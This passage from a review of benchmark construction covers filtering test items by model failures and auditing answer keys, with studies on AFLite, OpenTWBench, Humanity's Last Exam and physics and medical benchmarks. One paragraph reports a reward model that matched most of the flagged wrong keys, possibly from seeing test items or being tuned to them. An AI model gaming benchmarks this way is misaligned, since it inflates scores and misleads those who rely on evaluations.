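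Another weakness is that the reference labels came from an AI model, GPT-5.4, which judged whether each item was mislabeled based on other models' arguments for and against its key. If strong models make the same mistake about an item, GPT-5.4 may make it too and call a correct key wrong. This would make disagreement among the strongest models look like a more accurate sign of mislabeling than it is. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 test-takers hardly changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out shared errors. The researchers reviewed the most strongly flagged items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a key when the choice was a matter of taste.

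Some of the errors they confirmed are obvious. In one GSM8K item, Marin and his neighbor Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the answer key has 150, and 240 isn't among the options.

Land and Bikel read all 27 items that every general-purpose model failed, because the curves were uninformative for these items. They judged 22 to be mislabeled and 5 to be a matter of taste, so they found none with a clearly correct key. This evidence about unanimous failures is narrow, because 15 of the 27 items came from a single part of RM-Bench. That part deliberately pairs a very short preferred reply with a long, detailed one that contains an error, and the short replies were often too short to be useful. On an expert science test, more of the items that all models fail could be hard items with correct keys.

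Detecting mislabeled items also requires far more models than most filters use. Of the 100 items ranked most suspicious, 98% were mislabeled when the ranking used all 114 models, 90% when it used 29, and 71% when it used seven. With seven models, ranking by plain disagreement did slightly better. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. A test maker with a few filter models can collect suspicious items but can't reliably tell which are mislabeled.

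Wrong answer keys can also raise the scores of models that match them. In Land and Bikel's data, one reward model (a model trained to score other models' replies) matched 78% of the keys flagged as wrong on the reply-comparison tests, while similar models matched about 38%. The first model may have seen the test items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these tests. In a filtered set with many mislabeled items, such a model would have an advantage over models that answer correctly.

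### When one ability number is not enough

All these methods flag an item when results on it don't follow the models' overall ranking, but results can depart from that ranking for legitimate reasons. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 reasoning items. Of two models with almost the same accuracy (64.97% and 64.85%), one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. If most of a test measures one skill, a few valid items that measure another can look flawed.

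Some of the differences come from the format of the answers. Two versions of the same model differed by only 17 correct answers overall, but on a task about humorous names, the first was about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the second was about 35 points better when it was C. A test maker who removed the items that the first version answered correctly would keep fewer items with the answer A, even if those items were no easier than the rest.

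Human answers can help where model answers run out. If skilled people consistently solve an item that all models fail, the key is probably right. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2025), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, use this in AdvScore, a measure for test sets that are meant to be easy for people and hard for models. They fit two-parameter curves to human and model answers together and calculate, for each item, how much likelier a skilled person is to succeed than a skilled model. The item's score is then

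AdvScore = margin × (1 + informativeness) / (1 + expert disagreement)

The margin in AdvScore is the difference between people's and models' chances of success. Informativeness runs from 0 to 1 and rises with discrimination. The last term lowers the score when the most able people differ in their predicted chances of success, which can mean the item is ambiguous. If neither people nor models can solve an item, the margin and the score are close to zero, so model failure alone does not give an item a high score.

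Sung and colleagues applied AdvScore to four test sets, using ten language models. Their own set, AdvQA, scored 0.31, and TrickMe, an older set of questions written to fool models, scored 0.13. FM2, a fact-checking set, scored −0.07, and Bamboogle, a set of two-step general-knowledge questions, scored −0.21. The negative scores mean that skilled models now did better than skilled people on those sets. TrickMe scored highest against models from 2020, but its score fell sharply over the next four years. AdvQA's top score is less informative because its makers used AdvScore to reward the people who wrote the questions.

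A weakness of the measure is that it uses a single ability number. If discrimination is positive, the group with the higher ability is more likely to answer each item correctly. The sign of the margin therefore mostly reflects which group did better overall, and only its size varies from item to item. The method also needs people who can answer the questions. For AdvQA, Sung and colleagues recruited eight teams for a live competition and 165 people online, but far fewer people could attempt questions written by specialists for other specialists.

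## What filtering experiments and answer-key audits show

Most item response studies analyze finished test sets, without the discarded items. Researchers can observe a filter's effects more directly by applying it to a complete set and comparing scores before and after. They can also ask experts to recheck the answer keys of items that models failed.

### Eighteen filter models on four test sets

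*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used the AFLite algorithm with 18 different filter models to filter the sentence-pair sets SNLI and MNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. The models are long out of date, so only the comparisons among them are still of interest.

For each filter model, the researchers trained a copy on a small part of the training data and fed its internal representations of the items to many weak classifiers, which learned only from training items. The algorithm deleted any test item that enough classifiers predicted correctly, and the process repeated until a round removed few items. The researchers then tested separately trained copies of all 18 models on every filtered set.

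On the full MNLI set, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Scores fell less on the two common-sense sets, where most models stayed far above chance.

The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter model, especially on MNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues suggest that the filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the remaining items may be so hard that models mostly guess, which makes their order partly random. The scores fit the second interpretation. Under strong filters, scores on MNLI and SNLI fell between about 35% and 45%, so adjacent models in the ranking were about 0.6 points apart on average. If 1,000 items remained, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. On the common-sense sets, where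 scores stayed further from chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when tested on the set filtered by a copy of itself, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. This agrees with the earlier derivation of a second model's score. Chance failures probably explain little of the drop, because the tested copy and the filtering copy came from separate training runs. Both copies started from the same pretrained model and apparently shared its weaknesses.

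The same pattern appeared on ANLI, whose writers kept trying until a model failed. In the second and third rounds, most models scored at chance, but RoBERTa-Large, the filter model for those rounds, scored markedly below chance. Phang and colleagues had only two such filter models to examine and drew no firm conclusion from them.

Phang and colleagues also examined how often people agreed on the labels. Five crowdworkers had labeled each SNLI and MNLI item, and at least three had to agree. Agreement was consistently high on the items that AFLite deleted in its first pass. It was lower on the surviving items, and fell further as the filter model got stronger. This pattern would be expected if mislabeled and debatable items accumulate, but the researchers caution that the surviving items could be truly difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. Agreement rates alone can't separate these cases. Combining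 several filter models might be fairer to each of them, but the researchers expect that it would still leave too many low-agreement items, because every filter model they tried had that effect.

### A filter that removes only the easiest items

A milder filter did much less damage. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, started with 2,665 four-option items about everyday life in Taiwan and deleted only those that all seven filter models solved, which left 1,696.

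The researchers repeated the selection with one model left out, then tested that model on the resulting set to see how the filter would treat a new model. They report results for six models. Four scored within 3 points of the average for the models used for filtering. The two strongest scored 5.1 and 20.7 points above it. Both had also led on the full set, and removing items that every model solves widens existing gaps. The ranking matched the one on the full set, except that two models originally 0.8 points apart switched places and ended up 0.2 points apart.

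A filter this mild should distort less, for three reasons. First, an item that all seven models solve adds one correct answer to each model's total, so deleting it can't change their ranking. Second, the filter kept 64% of the pool, so even if it kept every mislabeled item, their share could grow by a factor of at most 1.6. Third, the filter kept an item if any of the seven models failed it, so no single model's weaknesses decided the content of the test.

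Being a filter model still lowered a model's score. Llama-3.3-70B scored 52.9% on items selected using only the other models' failures and 46.9% when its own failures were also used. The difference comes from 191 items that only Llama had failed, which entered the test only because Llama was a filter model. Across the six models, the drop ranged from 0.8 to 6.0 points.

The penalty for being a filter model is also large enough to account for a result that Huang and colleagues take as reassuring. Qwen3.8-27B, which had no part in the filtering, tied with gemma-4-31B at 59.0% on the filtered set. On the full set, gemma-4-31B had been 1.9 points ahead, and its penalty was 2.3 points.

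The experiment didn't measure the share of wrong keys before and after filtering, but later scores give an upper limit for the filtered set. By October 2026, about seven weeks after the researchers finalized the group of filter models, the best of 108 models scored 91.6% on that set. Unless that model's answers matched many wrong keys, at most about 8% of the keys are wrong.

### Humanity's Last Exam as a strict filter

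Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert questions introduced earlier, includes free-form questions only if every filter model failed them, and multiple-choice questions only if at most one model answered correctly. The filter models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and the filter for questions without images also used two more OpenAI models. The public set has 2,500 questions after expert review.

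When Phan and colleagues reran the filter models on the finished set, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. They attribute these scores to noise, since models answer inconsistently and sometimes guess right. They kept questions that models sometimes guess right instead of filtering harder, and they warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

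The warning follows from the rerun formula, but chance failures may account for only part of the rerun scores. About 24% of the items are multiple choice, and the rule allowed one filter model to solve each of them. If one of the four main filter models had solved every multiple-choice item, the four would have averaged 6% on the first attempt.

These scores are far below the 42.5% in the earlier worked example, where one failure by one model was enough to keep an item. Requiring several models to fail evidently removed most of the items that a model had missed by chance. Weaknesses specific to the filter models don't seem to explain much of the low scores, since DeepSeek-R1, which was not a filter model, scored 8.5% on the text-only items, compared with 7.8% for o1. Most items in the set therefore either were very hard for all models of the time or have wrong answer keys.

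Expert review reduced the second group but couldn't eliminate it. Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. The organizers later paid for error reports, recruited students to solve a sample of the questions, and had experts audit two samples of 200. From the second sample, they estimated that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the public set. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Disagreement doesn't prove that a key is wrong. Phan and colleagues note that some answers rest on the writer's laboratory experience, which an outside reviewer can't easily check.

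The filter could account for much of that 15.4%. Only about 13,000 of some 70,000 attempts passed it, which could raise the share of mislabeled items by a factor of up to 5.4. A pool with 3% wrong keys could then produce a filtered set with about 16%. This calculation is rough because the attempts may include several versions of one question and reviewers removed an unknown number of errors. The organizers also didn't publish an error rate for the questions that models solved, so nobody can tell how many of the disputed keys are there because of the filter and how many because questions at this level are hard to write.

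### Physics audits that start from a model's failures

By 2026, models had become good enough that their remaining failures could help reveal errors in the answer keys. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on the 202 text-only physics items in Humanity's Last Exam. The model averaged 47.3% over four attempts. In a separate run, they gave it up to five attempts per item and collected the 98 items it never solved. Physics PhD students then judged whether each failure was due to the item, the automatic grader or the model.

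They did the same for three test sets that draw largely on existing exercises and examinations, with up to five attempts per item on PHYBench and one on the other two.

| Test set | Items tested | Failures audited | Flawed question or key | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
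| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

In the three sets from public sources, 148 of the 152 audited failures were due to errors in the item or the grader. Some of these errors are obvious. The PHYBench grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key expressed the same quantity as √6P/18. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for a ratio that can't be negative, but its key was −√2 instead of 2 − √2.

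If a test maker had filtered the 100 UGPhysics items with a strong model, GPT-5.6-Sol, 22 would have remained. Of these, 18 have a flawed question or key, and only one is a real failure by the model.

After the experts removed the 86 flawed items from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 78.7% on the remaining 116. The size of that rise is weak evidence by itself, because if a model scores zero on 86 of 202 items, deleting them lifts an average of 47.3% to 82.3%, whatever the reason for deleting them. The result therefore depends on whether the experts judged those items correctly.

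Two reviewers examined 84 of the 98 failures and disagreed on 24, which a third reviewer settled. In 13 of those cases, one reviewer blamed the item and the other blamed the model. If all 13 items were sound and the model was wrong, the corrected score would be about 71%. The reviewers saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, and either could have biased them toward the model's answer.

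Auditing only failures also biases the corrected score upward. An expert who checks only the items a model failed will find the wrong answer keys that lowered its score but none of those it happened to match. Nobody audited the 104 items that GPT-5.6-Sol solved at least once in the collection run. If 20 of them were flawed and the model had solved them every time, removing them would lower its score from 78.7% to about 74%.

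The bias also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 scored within 0.3 points of one another before the audit, and 78.7%, 75.7% and 72.8% after it. Part of that gap may be real, but the audit favored GPT-5.6-Sol because experts checked only the items it had failed. A flawed item that GPT-5.6-Sol solved and Fable 5 failed stayed in the test and still counted against Fable 5. Filtering a test set by a model's failures has the opposite effect, putting that model at a disadvantage on the filtered set.

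Ansari and colleagues avoided this problem with CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 expert-written items on condensed matter theory. Experts reviewed every item, whether or not the model had solved it. They found flaws in 30 items, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Large corrections are therefore possible without selecting on failures, although each item had only one reviewer.

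Ansari and colleagues' audit of Humanity's Last Exam found flaws in at least 43% of the physics items, far above the 15.4% disagreement rate that the exam's organizers reported for the whole set. The procedures also differed. The organizers let question writers answer objections before counting a disagreement, while Ansari and colleagues let reviewers decide and counted a question as flawed if it omitted an assumption needed to determine the answer. The true rate of wrong keys could be well below 43%, because an underspecified question can still have the answer its writer intended.

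### A blinded audit of medical items

Comparing failed and solved items from the same test sets is more informative. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical items from four test sets. All twelve solved 1,448 items, and all twelve missed 107. The researchers then audited the answer keys for three groups of items, shuffled together so that the auditor did not know an item's group or any model's answer.

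| Group of items | Items audited | Keys flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 | 61% |
| Disputed among the four leading models | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| Solved by all twelve models (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0% |

A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, audited the keys. It answered each question before judging the key, and a flag counted only if a second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, also rejected it. Of the 65 flagged keys in the first group, the auditor called 18 wrong and one outdated. The other 46 had an equally defensible alternative answer or an ambiguous question. Strictly mislabeled items made up about a sixth of the universal failures, and debatable items made up a much larger share.

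The auditor may have made the same mistakes as the test-takers, as the AI judge may have in Land and Bikel's study, and blinding doesn't prevent this. Shared mistakes would lead the auditor to reject correct keys that all twelve models missed and to accept wrong keys that all twelve matched. Both errors would exaggerate the difference between the first and last groups. Nananukul and Kejriwal released the flagged keys for review but did not have clinicians judge them.

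Removing all 125 flagged items raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking unchanged, except that it broke a tie between two DeepSeek models. An item that all twelve models miss lowers their scores equally, so removing it can't reorder them. The flagged items also made up only 4% of the total. If a test maker had kept only the 107 items that every model missed, 61% of them would have had flagged keys, and the ranking of later models could depend heavily on those flagged items.

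### The comparison that is still missing

None of these audits compares a model-filtered test set with the pool it came from. The medical audit comes closest, because its three groups belong to the same collection. But it leaves out 1,076 items outside those groups, and finding no flags among 60 solved items is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so the overall share of flawed keys before filtering is unknown. The four physics audits that started from GPT-5.6-Sol's failures leave out the items it solved, and the audits of Humanity's Last Exam cover only questions that had already passed the filter.

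To test directly whether filtering raises the share of wrong answer keys, researchers could draw random samples from the pool before filtering and from the finished set, mix them, and have human experts check every key without seeing any model's answer. If 5% of the keys were wrong before filtering and 15% afterward, about 140 items from each source would usually be enough to detect the difference. That is fewer than the 200 items in each audit of Humanity's Last Exam. For that exam, the pre-filtering sample could come from the attempts its organizers logged.
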